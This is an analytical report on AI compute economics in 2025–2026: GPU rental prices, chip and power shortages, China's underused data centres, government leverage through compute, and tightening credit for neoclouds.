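Demand was also moving away from what the builders had planned for, and some centres were out of date before they opened. Companies were training fewer models of their own and doing more inference. Training can be done far from users, which suits remote provinces with cheap land and power, but a chatbot has to answer quickly, so its operator will usually prefer a centre near its customers.

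### Scarce chips in a country with idle ones

American export controls help explain how China could have too much computing capacity but too few good chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of Nvidia's most capable accelerators, including the H100, so traders smuggled them in. MIT Technology Review reports that an H100 sold for up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on the black market at the height of demand.

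Ten centres with 500 chips each can't replace one centre with 5,000 for training a large model. A centre full of Chinese-made accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, may be little help to a team whose software runs on Nvidia's. Both kinds of centre would still add to the official total of installed capacity.

Q in the formula should therefore include only the hours that a particular developer can use. A Chinese city with a large, legally acquired Nvidia cluster might have had strong leverage in 2025, because export controls left developers with few alternatives. A city with a half-empty data hall of mixed chips had almost no leverage, because a tenant facing burdensome conditions could go to other cities that were just as eager to fill their halls.

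### Vouchers, scheduling and limits on building

Chinese authorities have tried to bring users to the idle machines. Shanghai and other cities offer vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for rented computing time. Like India's subsidy, they lower the price the user pays, which helps most when a developer has suitable work but too little money. A voucher can't shorten a remote centre's response time or turn mixed chips into a training cluster. If a company would have rented the same hours anyway, the voucher lowers its bill without increasing use.

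A city could attach conditions to its vouchers, but a voucher for 40% of a company's compute bill loses half its value when GPU rental prices halve, so the city has to demand less in return.

National scheduling addresses the problem of distance by sending work to wherever machines are free. Since 2022, the central government's East Data, West Computing programme has promoted data-centre hubs in western provinces and networks to connect them with the richer east. National scheduling suits jobs that can wait, such as processing a large archive overnight, better than live services. It could also give the central government more leverage than any one city has, since a developer who refused its terms could not turn to another city in the same pool. But developers could still use private clouds, and pooling does not create the large Nvidia clusters they lack.

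Beijing has also tried to limit local governments' construction of new data centres. Building fewer would reduce waste and eventually support rental prices, but it would not help developers who need chips that export controls keep out.

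## The second shortage, from late 2025 to autumn 2026

While Chinese cities were looking for tenants, customers elsewhere were renting the last spare H100s. The one-year contract price stayed near its October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour until January 2026, then rose by a third in two months, returning to its spring 2024 level by March. The table continues SemiAnalysis's series and again shows the value of a year's free use of a thousand accelerators, calculated at the contract midpoint.

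| Period | On demand, $ per GPU-hour | One-year contract, $ per GPU-hour | Value of 8.76 million free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2025 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–2.00 | $15.1 million |
| January 2026 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 | $15.5 million |
| February 2026 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 | $18.2 million |
| March 2026 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 | $20.6 million |
| April 2026 | sold out | 2.10–2.70 | $21.0 million |

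Rents for newer chips rose faster. Tunguz (2026), using an index from the data firm Ornn, gives the rent for a B200 as $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 in late April. SemiAnalysis's composite for the B200 was $3.68 in April, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Some customers were offering Amazon $14 an hour for B200s that it could take back at any time.

Prices were higher still in autumn. The index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 in mid-October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 at $2.95 in late November, the H200 at $6.88, the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. These are "implied" prices and don't directly continue the earlier series. The H200 figure looks high for a chip that differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, and it had jumped by 14.7% in a week. The B200 and B300 figures are easier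 to believe because they are close to what CoreWeave was charging for short contracts. By then, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was reporting a sudden excess of supply, and SpaceX was cutting its rental prices, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

### Agents, memory and wafers

The most visible new source of demand was coding agents, which write and test software over many steps and call a model at each one. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later, and SemiAnalysis links much of the increase to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, think revenue would have grown even faster with more computing power. Image and video generators and companies running open-weight models also added to demand.

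SemiAnalysis believes that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. If so, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. But SemiAnalysis bases that estimate largely on its own heavy use of coding agents, and a business with less to automate might cut back sooner. Demand did outrun supply, even though, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens still appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

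Since 2023, the bottleneck in chip production had moved from packaging to the processors themselves. The packaging shortage was easing, partly because firms other than TSMC could do some of the work. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their accelerators to TSMC's N3 process, which had mostly been used for phone and laptop chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC had to build more cleanrooms before it could install more equipment.

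If phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Each of those chips would also need high-bandwidth memory, which was scarce too. A gigabyte of it takes up about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so manufacturers could produce less ordinary memory as they made more of it.

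Ordinary memory then held up AI servers as well. In early 2026 contract prices for the type used in servers were heading for five times their level a year earlier. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and that some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters because the returns no longer looked good enough. This reduced the supply of new machines that would have eased the shortage.

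The remaining constraint was the supply of buildings with power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the time from approval to running chips at about 24 months in the United States and two to three years in most of the other countries it covers. Connecting a new data centre to the grid takes five to seven years in Britain and up to seven in Germany. Many American developers avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, but large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive. More spending could not fix this quickly. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and found that it still would not meet demand, partly because some of it went to leases and power contracts for later years.

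By spring 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, so a government that noticed the shortage then was too late to solve it by ordering more compute. Only governments whose chips were already installed and running had any compute to offer.

### Longer commitments

Sellers used the shortage to raise prices and set stricter terms. According to *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026), CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. Some customers signing for four years or more agreed to pay over 20% in advance, which had previously been rare.

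A longer minimum rental term can matter more to a start-up than a higher price. In October 2025 a company could rent 64 H100s for a year for about $950,000. At the April 2026 price, a year cost $1.35 million, but a three-year minimum at the same hourly rate meant committing to $4 million. A start-up that needed the chips for only one year and refused a government's offer of free time could therefore pay anywhere from $1.35 million to $4 million, depending on how much of the remaining two years it could sublet. If the government required a $1 million outside audit in return for the free time, that condition was too expensive in October 2025 but worth accepting again by April.

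Customers who wanted new chips without a long commitment paid far more for them. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects the yearly revenue per megawatt that data-centre companies disclosed or that could be worked out from their filings. The last column below converts these figures into an hourly price per chip, using SemiAnalysis's rule that 50 megawatts power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The conversion is rough, because the companies count megawatts in different ways and some contracts cover other chips.

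| Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate $ per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | $40 million | 9.50 |
| IREN, three years | over $20 million | over 4.75 |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | 4.30–4.45 |
| Nscale, average | $13.45 million | 3.20 |
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | 2.30 |

A buyer who committed for a few months paid two to four times as much per hour as one who committed for five years. The longer contracts may have been cheaper partly because they were signed before the shortage. The rest of the gap is the price of flexibility. Neoclouds prefer long contracts because they can borrow against them, which is harder when the customer might leave in three months.

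A government that has paid for its chips from taxes has no such lender, so it can offer three months on a cluster without requiring a three-year contract. Such short rentals were the most expensive kind of computing time to buy in 2026. Renting 64 Blackwell chips for three months would have cost about $1.3 million at CoreWeave's rate. Few governments had Blackwell chips to lend, but many start-ups could have done the same work on a larger number of older chips.

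### Why older chips gained value

In 2026 B200s were neither cheap nor plentiful, and customers who could not get them took H100s instead. SemiAnalysis adds that H100s still gave the best value for some training jobs. Most of the market had expected B200s to be cheap and plentiful enough to keep pushing H100 rents down, as they had begun to do in 2025.

Existing customers also kept their H100s, which would normally have returned to the market for start-ups to rent. AI labs renewed the contracts on their old clusters while they waited for new ones, some at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Some renewals run through 2028, when an H100 delivered in 2023 will be about five years old.

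The parity calculation that valued an H100 at $0.98 an hour in early 2025 gives about $4.20 at the B200's implied price in late November 2026. The H100 actually rented for $2.95, which made it a bargain for anyone whose work would fit on it. But some work would not fit. Tunguz notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, could handle longer inputs and needed the extra memory of Blackwell chips.

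Tunguz therefore reads the widening gap between B200 and H200 rents, which reached $1.80 in late April, as a sign that older chips were losing value. They were losing value only relative to newer chips, since an H200 then rented for $3.15 on the same index, more than a B200 had cost in early March. The gap is a concern for an owner who plans to replace old chips, but a government bargaining with the chips it already has benefits from the higher rent.

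Britain benefited in this way without doing anything. The value of a full year of Isambard-AI's hours fell by $61 million between the contract and October 2025, then regained more than half of that by April 2026. On-demand capacity was sold out for every type of accelerator, so even machines older than Isambard-AI were worth more to users who could find nothing else. These gains gave governments more leverage over start-ups and university groups. Their leverage over the largest developers depended on how much compute they held.

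### State and private capacity in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American AI developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. The developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI works mainly from their power use and spending, and the ranges are wide. OpenAI's range is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents.

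| Holder | H100 equivalents | Share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 1,583,000 | 91% |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 1,190,000 | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, December 2025 | 996,000 | 57% |
| SpaceXAI, December 2025 | 615,000 | 35% |
| EU gigafactories, if all seven are built | about 1,500,000 | 88% |
| IndiaAI programme (privately owned), mid-2026 | roughly 38,000 chips of mixed types | about 2% |
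| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.3% |
| American research pilot | about 5,000 | 0.3% |

The table leaves out the American national laboratories' supercomputers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe, state and private, together have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. That total is an upper limit on the state-owned computing power at those European centres.

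The EU's gigafactories would change this assessment, but they have not been built. The original plan was for up to five, each with around 100,000 AI chips. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The estimate in the table assumes that all seven would be the originally planned size and use Blackwell chips, each equivalent to 2.2 H100s.

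OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, shows how much computing capacity can be built during such a delay. It received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, the same month in which the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 GB200s, as many as a gigafactory would hold. By June 2026, construction had not begun on any gigafactory. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene at about 824 megawatts in November, four times its capacity a year before and enough for about 400,000 GB200s. It was the third-largest site, behind SpaceX's Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, which had reached 1,037 megawatts.

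Any public machine that takes years to build loses ground to the largest data centres before it opens. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Bristol opened its machine 21 months after ordering it. At that rate of growth, a machine that equalled the record when ordered would have an eighth of the record computing power after the same wait. Total supply is growing almost as fast. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped enough of Google's TPUs to equal 2 million H100s, more than all seven gigafactories would hold.

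Frontier developers also have many private owners to turn to. Epoch AI counts five hyperscalers as owning 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or the owners' own products, and a developer with enough money could try to outbid them. Anthropic had the money, since it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

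### Owning compute or hosting it

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should compete to host AI data centres and form a loose coalition to build them faster. A country that hosts a data centre can tax it, inspect it and regulate the companies using it. It also has more bargaining power, because a company that has spent billions on a site cannot easily leave. They expect host countries to have a substantial say over which safety evaluations developers must carry out. They also compare hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil producers' group, and think that even a single-digit share of world compute would give a government leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

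Private companies would own most of these data centres. The paper advises governments to offer speed rather than spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry. In its financial model, a typical 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life, and a one-year delay costs it about $550 million. Shortening approvals by a year is therefore worth about 26 times as much to the owner as a thousand free H100s for a year, at little cost to the treasury. In return, the government can ask for clean energy, investment in the grid or tax payments, and in principle for access to models for testing.

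The same model also suggests a limit on what a host can ask. If another country is equally attractive but takes a year longer to approve a site, the developer does better to go there once the host's conditions cost more than $550 million per 100 megawatts. The leading countries are close enough for this to matter, since a one-year delay would drop the United States from near the top of the paper's ranking to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Common rules across the coalition would remove some of the developer's alternatives, much as pooling would for China's half-empty cities. The paper proposes shared standards for transparency and incident reporting, but getting a dozen governments to refuse the same investor is harder than getting them to approve projects faster.

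Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that most governments know what they want the compute for. *Datacenter Delusions* (2025) sets out four goals that a country might have. It might want to run a few sensitive AI systems at home, such as those managing its power grid; run all its AI at home, so that no foreign supplier could cut it off; train specialised models on military or confidential data; or try to train frontier models. Each goal needs different chips, security and staff. Leicht found that most national plans, at 100,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents, were not designed for any of these goals, and called this "No Man's Land".

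Leicht also considered whether a country could export computing power as others export oil. A major oil state in the 2010s produced around 5% of the world's oil, and in the best case only the United Arab Emirates seemed likely to reach a similar share of compute. The EU's gigafactories and France's plans together would reach perhaps 2% if they opened in early 2027. They will not open by then, and each month of delay reduces their share.

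By October 2026 short contracts were earning far more than long ones. For a time at least, this contradicted Leicht's argument that renting out small batches of chips at short notice was a poor business. He had reasoned that prices were low and volatile and that the good contracts went to large, reliable suppliers. A government with a middling cluster and no strategy could have rented it out at excellent rates, if the cluster was already running. But the unsold servers of late November support his point about volatility, and a data centre has to cover its costs for much longer than one good year.

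The two pieces disagree less than they appear to about leverage over frontier developers, since both imply that a few thousand state-owned chips will not influence OpenAI or Anthropic. Hosting private data centres is a more realistic route to leverage, because private companies pay for the machines and the government contributes land, permits and power that they cannot get elsewhere as quickly. But the data centres can be attacked, as when Iran struck two of Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. A government that switched off a foreign company's data centre to win a dispute would also find it hard to attract the next one.

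### The American government as a customer

In June 2026 some commentators suggested that the US government had begun competing for scarce compute. Anthropic had released one of its models, Claude Mythos, to only a few dozen organisations. In *The White House Is Now Hoarding AI Tokens*, an article for an investment website, Ehsan relays a claim by the hosts of the podcast *The AI Daily Brief*. They said that officials had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more customers access partly because tokens were scarce and the officials wanted them for the government.

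This is thin evidence for the headline. Ehsan does not name an official, an agency or a quantity of tokens. The article also cites a betting market that expected the federal government to get access to Mythos, but the government could have access without keeping others out. Officials could also have wanted to limit the number of users for security reasons. Tunguz attributes Anthropic's restrictions to both capacity and security.

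If the claim is true, the shortage gave Anthropic leverage over the government. A ministry that wants more tokens from a private model depends on the company that runs it, and owning accelerators helps only if the company agrees to run the model on them. But a government with a large, secure cluster could bargain by offering to host Mythos for its own staff, which would free some of Anthropic's rented machines for paying customers.

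### What frontier developers gave for compute

Governments could hardly have hoped for a better time to bargain with frontier developers than spring 2026. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was leaving some projects aside "because we don't have enough compute". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked his company's rapid growth to an exponentially increasing need for computing power, according to Parekh in *AI*.

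Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer. By February 2025, Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s, or 37 times that of Isambard-AI. Anthropic paid for speed and flexibility. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google allow cancellation at 90 days' notice after an initial period. The bank HSBC estimates that they bring in $22 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million in the five-year contracts above. Frontier developers were evidently willing to pay a great deal for compute, even to a competitor. But a supplier needed hundreds of thousands of chips to get such a deal, and no Western government had that many to offer.

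There is no evidence that any government traded computing time for safety testing, openness or reporting from a frontier developer in 2026. The American government did obtain safety commitments, but through a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

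Nothing suggests that these companies accepted an outside audit in order to get compute from a government, though it is the sort of condition a government might attach. Nvidia designs the chips, and Google, Meta and SpaceX own vast numbers of them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs and had been short of capacity all year. If the companies had been bargaining for computing time, those two would probably have conceded more than the others, but all six accepted the same deadline.

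## Tighter credit for AI data centres in autumn 2026

Neoclouds buy most of their chips with borrowed money, so the number of accelerators they can offer depends on lenders as well as on Nvidia. In July, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, expected finance to become one of the main limits on building clusters for anyone but the largest customers. From August, lenders and bond investors asked for better terms, and in November some GPU rents began to fall.

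### How a chip-backed loan works

A neocloud that wants a new cluster often sets up a separate company to own it. This company borrows most of the purchase price, buys the chips and repays the loan out of the rent. The chips are collateral, so the lender can seize them if payments stop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to* (2026), a lender wants to know who must pay the rent and for how long, whether they must pay for unused hours, and whether they can cancel or renegotiate.

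Lenders usually care more about the customer's contract than about the chips. In the standard deal, a hyperscaler signs for five years or guarantees the rent, and the lender mostly assesses the hyperscaler's credit. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta, only 0.9 percentage points more than the yield on Meta's own bonds. CoreWeave's bonds without such backing yielded about 10%. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a rise in funding costs from 5.62% to 10% would cut a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

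The advance rate is the share of an accelerator's cost that a lender will finance. In July 2026 it was typically 70–80%. If an installed accelerator costs $50,000, an advance rate of 80% means the lender puts up $40,000 and the owner $10,000. At 50%, the owner has to put up $25,000. The table shows how many accelerators an owner with $1 billion of its own money could buy at each rate.

| Advance rate | Owner's share per accelerator | Accelerators that $1 billion supports |
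|---|---|---|
| 80% | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| 70% | $15,000 | 67,000 |
| 60% | $20,000 | 50,000 |
| 50% | $25,000 | 40,000 |

The first ten-point cut removes a third of the accelerators, more than any later cut. Lenders could slow construction a great deal without going anywhere near 50%.

Banks set the size of a loan by comparing the cluster's income with the loan payments. For clusters with a guarantee from Nvidia, they want income of at least 1.3 times the payments. On a $40,000 loan at 6%, repaid in equal instalments over five years, the owner pays about $9,500 a year, so the accelerator must earn $12,350 a year after running costs, or $1.41 an hour. If the interest rate rises to 10% and the income stays the same, the bank can lend only $36,000, or 72% of the accelerator's cost. At 15%, it can lend only 64%.

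A short contract can shrink the loan even more. If the interest rate stays at 6% but the lender counts only the three years of income the customer has signed for, the loan falls to $25,400, an advance rate of 51%.

CoreWeave has persuaded lenders to count on income from after its current contracts end. On 10 August it closed a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) compares this loan with one CoreWeave took in May, which had the same credit ratings but was backed by contracts that lasted as long as the debt. The August loan cost one percentage point more, or $26 million a year on the full amount.

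Global Data Center Hub treats that extra point as the market's price for the two uncovered years. This is a rough estimate at best, because the customers were different and credit may have become more expensive for everyone in the meantime. If CoreWeave repays the same amount of principal each year, it will still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ends. It will then have to renew the contracts or find new tenants at the market rent.

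If CoreWeave could not do that, its lenders might struggle too. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its Colossus data centre and rent it out until they have their money back. But about 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year, and a cluster may lose much of its value if the staff who know its faults leave. However, CoreWeave recently rented out A100s, a 2020 design, until 2029. That contract was signed during a shortage, so it is weak evidence of what old chips would fetch in a glut.

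### Discounted bonds and cautious banks

The first signs of trouble were small discounts on high-yield bonds, which companies without a strong credit rating sell to investors. 董静 (2026) relays The Information's reporting on these sales in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. In mid-August Zenith Arc sold bonds for a data centre at 99.5 cents on the dollar. By early October CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta, had sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents, with interest of 7.875%. All four high-yield data-centre deals since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before that.

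CleanSpark's discount cost it only about $35 million, but it was a sign that investors now wanted a higher return for the risk that the building would be finished late. A tenant as creditworthy as Meta had usually been enough to satisfy them.

Oracle gave banks a new reason to worry in late September, when it told the developer of its New Mexico site that a delay in the power supply was beyond its control and tried to use the delay to postpone or escape its obligations. People close to the $18 billion loan thought Oracle would have to pay its rent anyway. Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi, which had all led large loans for AI data centres, were already becoming more selective.

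Credit tightened partly because of pressures outside the neocloud business. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies had sold almost $160 billion of bonds that year, competing for the same investors' money. The Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates as investors grew more doubtful about borrowing for chips, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*. Borrowing costs were almost high enough to make some projects unprofitable, but 董静 also reports that no developer had yet withdrawn a major deal.

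Borrowing became harder in October. On 13 October, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, reported that debt for a Norwegian project with Anthropic's backing was on offer at high interest rates and with a provision tied to credit ratings. The same week, investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily. CoreWeave had issued them in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by 16 October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Bond yields rise when prices fall, and for a five-year bond this rise would mean a price drop from 100 cents on the dollar to about 82.

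Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt had reached about 12% of the amount insured. The higher yield on CoreWeave's existing bonds does not change what the company pays on them, but it shows roughly what new unsecured borrowing would cost. CoreWeave already spent a quarter of its revenue on interest in the second quarter, when it lost $626 million. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, still thought projects could raise money at some price.

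On 25 October Musk went much further, writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from other businesses. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, takes this as confirmation that lenders now want a source of repayment that does not depend on the price of compute. But Musk runs SpaceX, which had borrowed $40 billion for GPUs and competes with the neoclouds. And the neocloud Nebius did get a loan that month, though it was for only 364 days (Second Order by TKN, *Neoclouds Stack*, 2026), so Nebius will have to replace it within a year.

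Feeley also argues that GPUs lose value faster than their owners repay the loans. The evidence is the fall in H100 rents up to October 2025, but rents have risen a lot since. The argument will be stronger if rents keep falling as they did in November 2026.

By mid-November, banks were selling loans tied to data centres and AI chips. Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they wanted less exposure to AI debt as public opposition to data centres grew. A bank that sells a loan can lend the money again, so these sales are weaker evidence of tighter credit than a refusal to lend would be. The discounts buyers received on the loans would be better evidence.

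### Nvidia's guarantees

Nvidia had been trying to keep credit available to its customers for much of the year. Under one programme, it promises to rent a neocloud's chips for six years if nobody else will pay an agreed minimum. In an example by Nishball and colleagues, the minimum for a GB300 in the first year is $3.68 an hour. A neocloud that finds a customer at $6.75 keeps the first $3.68 and gives Nvidia 40% of the other $3.07. If it finds no customer, it breaks even or makes a small loss on Nvidia's payments, but it can still repay the lender.

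The programme was meant partly for small customers. Lenders preferred five-year contracts with hyperscalers, so few neoclouds offered a one-year rental in July, and some of those wanted the whole price in advance. At the October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, a start-up paying in advance to rent 64 H100s for a year would have owed $1.5 million.

In August Nvidia announced a much larger plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone and other financial companies to raise over $500 billion for loans secured on its chips. Nvidia could choose to cover up to a quarter of that amount, or $125 billion. The lenders had signed only preliminary agreements.

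Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (1 October 2026) describes lenders who valued the chips less highly than Nvidia did. It cites three banking sources who thought Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal, or find customers with strong credit ratings to cover the debt. Nvidia maintained that its chips could support long-term finance. Its most optimistic claim was that some chips can earn money for a decade, about twice the length of a typical loan.

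Nvidia then became more selective itself. In August it had agreed to guarantee $105 billion of financing for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. On 17 November Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's removal, said it was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the OpenAI guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. The guarantee therefore does not cover a project that stalls before then. Kress said Nvidia was explaining existing terms.

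These guarantees also make lenders more dependent on Nvidia. If demand for AI computing collapsed, Nvidia would have to pay out on many guarantees while its own sales were falling.

### The claim that lenders cut advance rates to 50%

The best recent figure for lenders' advance rates is still the 70–80% from July. There is no good evidence that lenders cut them to 50% in autumn 2026, and the claim seems to have no original report behind it. In August SiliconANGLE, drawing on the analyst Ben Thompson, warned that lenders might impose terms such as lower advance rates even while clusters were sold out.

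An average advance rate could hide wide differences between borrowers. A company that banks refuse to lend to has an advance rate of zero, while SpaceX or a neocloud with Meta as its tenant may still borrow most of the cost. The 50% line in the table is best read as what could happen to a middling borrower with three-year contracts.

### Why a downturn can move rents either way

If neoclouds cannot borrow, their existing clusters are unaffected, but they open fewer new ones over the following year or two. Customers then compete for fewer chips than they expected, which pushes up rental prices.

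If developers run short of money, GPU rents fall, and can fall quickly. A start-up that fails to raise its next round stops renting when its contract ends, or sublets what it can't use. Even a frontier developer may be able to stop renting soon, as Anthropic can at SpaceX from early 2027.

Suppose customers rent 5% fewer GPU hours whenever rents rise by 10%. If tight credit leaves the market with 10% fewer chips than planned, rents have to rise by about 20% to bring demand into line with supply. If developers lose enough funding to want 10% fewer hours at any given price, rents have to fall by about 20%. If both happen together, rents barely move, but developers do 10% less computing than they would have done. We don't know how strongly customers actually respond to prices, but the example shows why steady rents are poor evidence of a healthy market.

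Tighter credit for neoclouds could leave start-ups with less compute to rent without reducing the total number of chips. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a hyperscaler with plenty of cash can buy the servers that a neocloud can no longer afford, and it may keep many of them for its own products.

A single company can also face both problems. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on outside developers who borrow to build data centres for them. If those loans become too expensive, the sites open late and the two companies have to rent elsewhere for longer.

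### Whether tight credit raised rents in the autumn

Rents rose steeply while credit was tightening. Changes in Ornn's index of actual rentals imply that the hourly rent for a B200 rose by more than 60% in eleven weeks, from about $6.10 in late August to $9.95 on 8 November. The changes appear in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a report by the financial news service Cailianshe.

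The credit squeeze could not have affected the supply of chips so quickly, because a new cluster takes months to build even after the chips are ordered. If a neocloud lost its loan in September, the cluster would not have opened until about the turn of the year anyway, and probably later. Clusters already under way were mostly funded. CoreWeave alone had $10 billion of agreed loans that it had not yet drawn at the end of June.

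Firms can switch from buying to renting much faster. A company that planned to buy a thousand accelerators with $10 million of its own money, and now needs $25 million, can look for a rental the same day. That could raise rents immediately. But the servers it gives up go to another buyer, who may well rent them out, so the net effect is smaller. Nobody has published a count of the firms that switched. Customers who expected a shortage in 2027 may also have signed contracts early, which would have pushed rents up too.

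Rents had also been climbing since early in the year, too soon for credit to be the main cause. In August, before most of the credit events, CoreWeave's near-term capacity was effectively sold out, and an auction of capacity at Nebius cleared 15% above the previous record.

Data on customers' spending support this explanation less clearly. Among the tens of thousands of American companies whose spending Ramp manages, spending on AI tokens jumped by 42% in July but grew by only about 3% over the next three months, which doesn't look like a surge in demand. But the price of Anthropic's tokens roughly halved between late August and late November, so customers could have used far more tokens without spending more. More efficient software may have partly caused the fall in price, in which case the extra use needed fewer additional chips.

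After 8 November, GPU rents fell while credit kept tightening. By the last week of the month, CoreWeave's bonds were at a record low, and the finance arm of the server maker HPE had said it would not lend to AI cloud start-ups that needed a lot of capital. If a lack of credit had been driving rents, they should have stayed high. The switch from buying to renting probably added something to the autumn rise in rents, but strong demand and the older limits on chips, memory and power explain it better.

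### SpaceX's rent cut and Anthropic's H200s

In late November, reports that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips and that Anthropic was returning 50,000 H200s raised fears of a glut. SpaceX资讯 traces both reports to one note that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients that week. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) and 钛媒體's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* repeat the note's figures, so the many headlines all come from one source.

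According to the note, SpaceX lowered its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, a cut of 20–35%. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were so scarce, and the cut removed most of it, bringing their price down to roughly what Anthropic and Google were paying. SpaceX also had its own reasons to cut early, since it rents mainly on short contracts and will install a large number of newer Nvidia chips in 2027.

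On 28 November, Musk acknowledged that prices were falling for groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer, but wrote that some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an interest in making demand look strong, but rents for single servers and large clusters had also diverged in 2025. Start-ups and university groups, the usual users of state compute, rent the smaller groups of GPUs that were getting cheaper.

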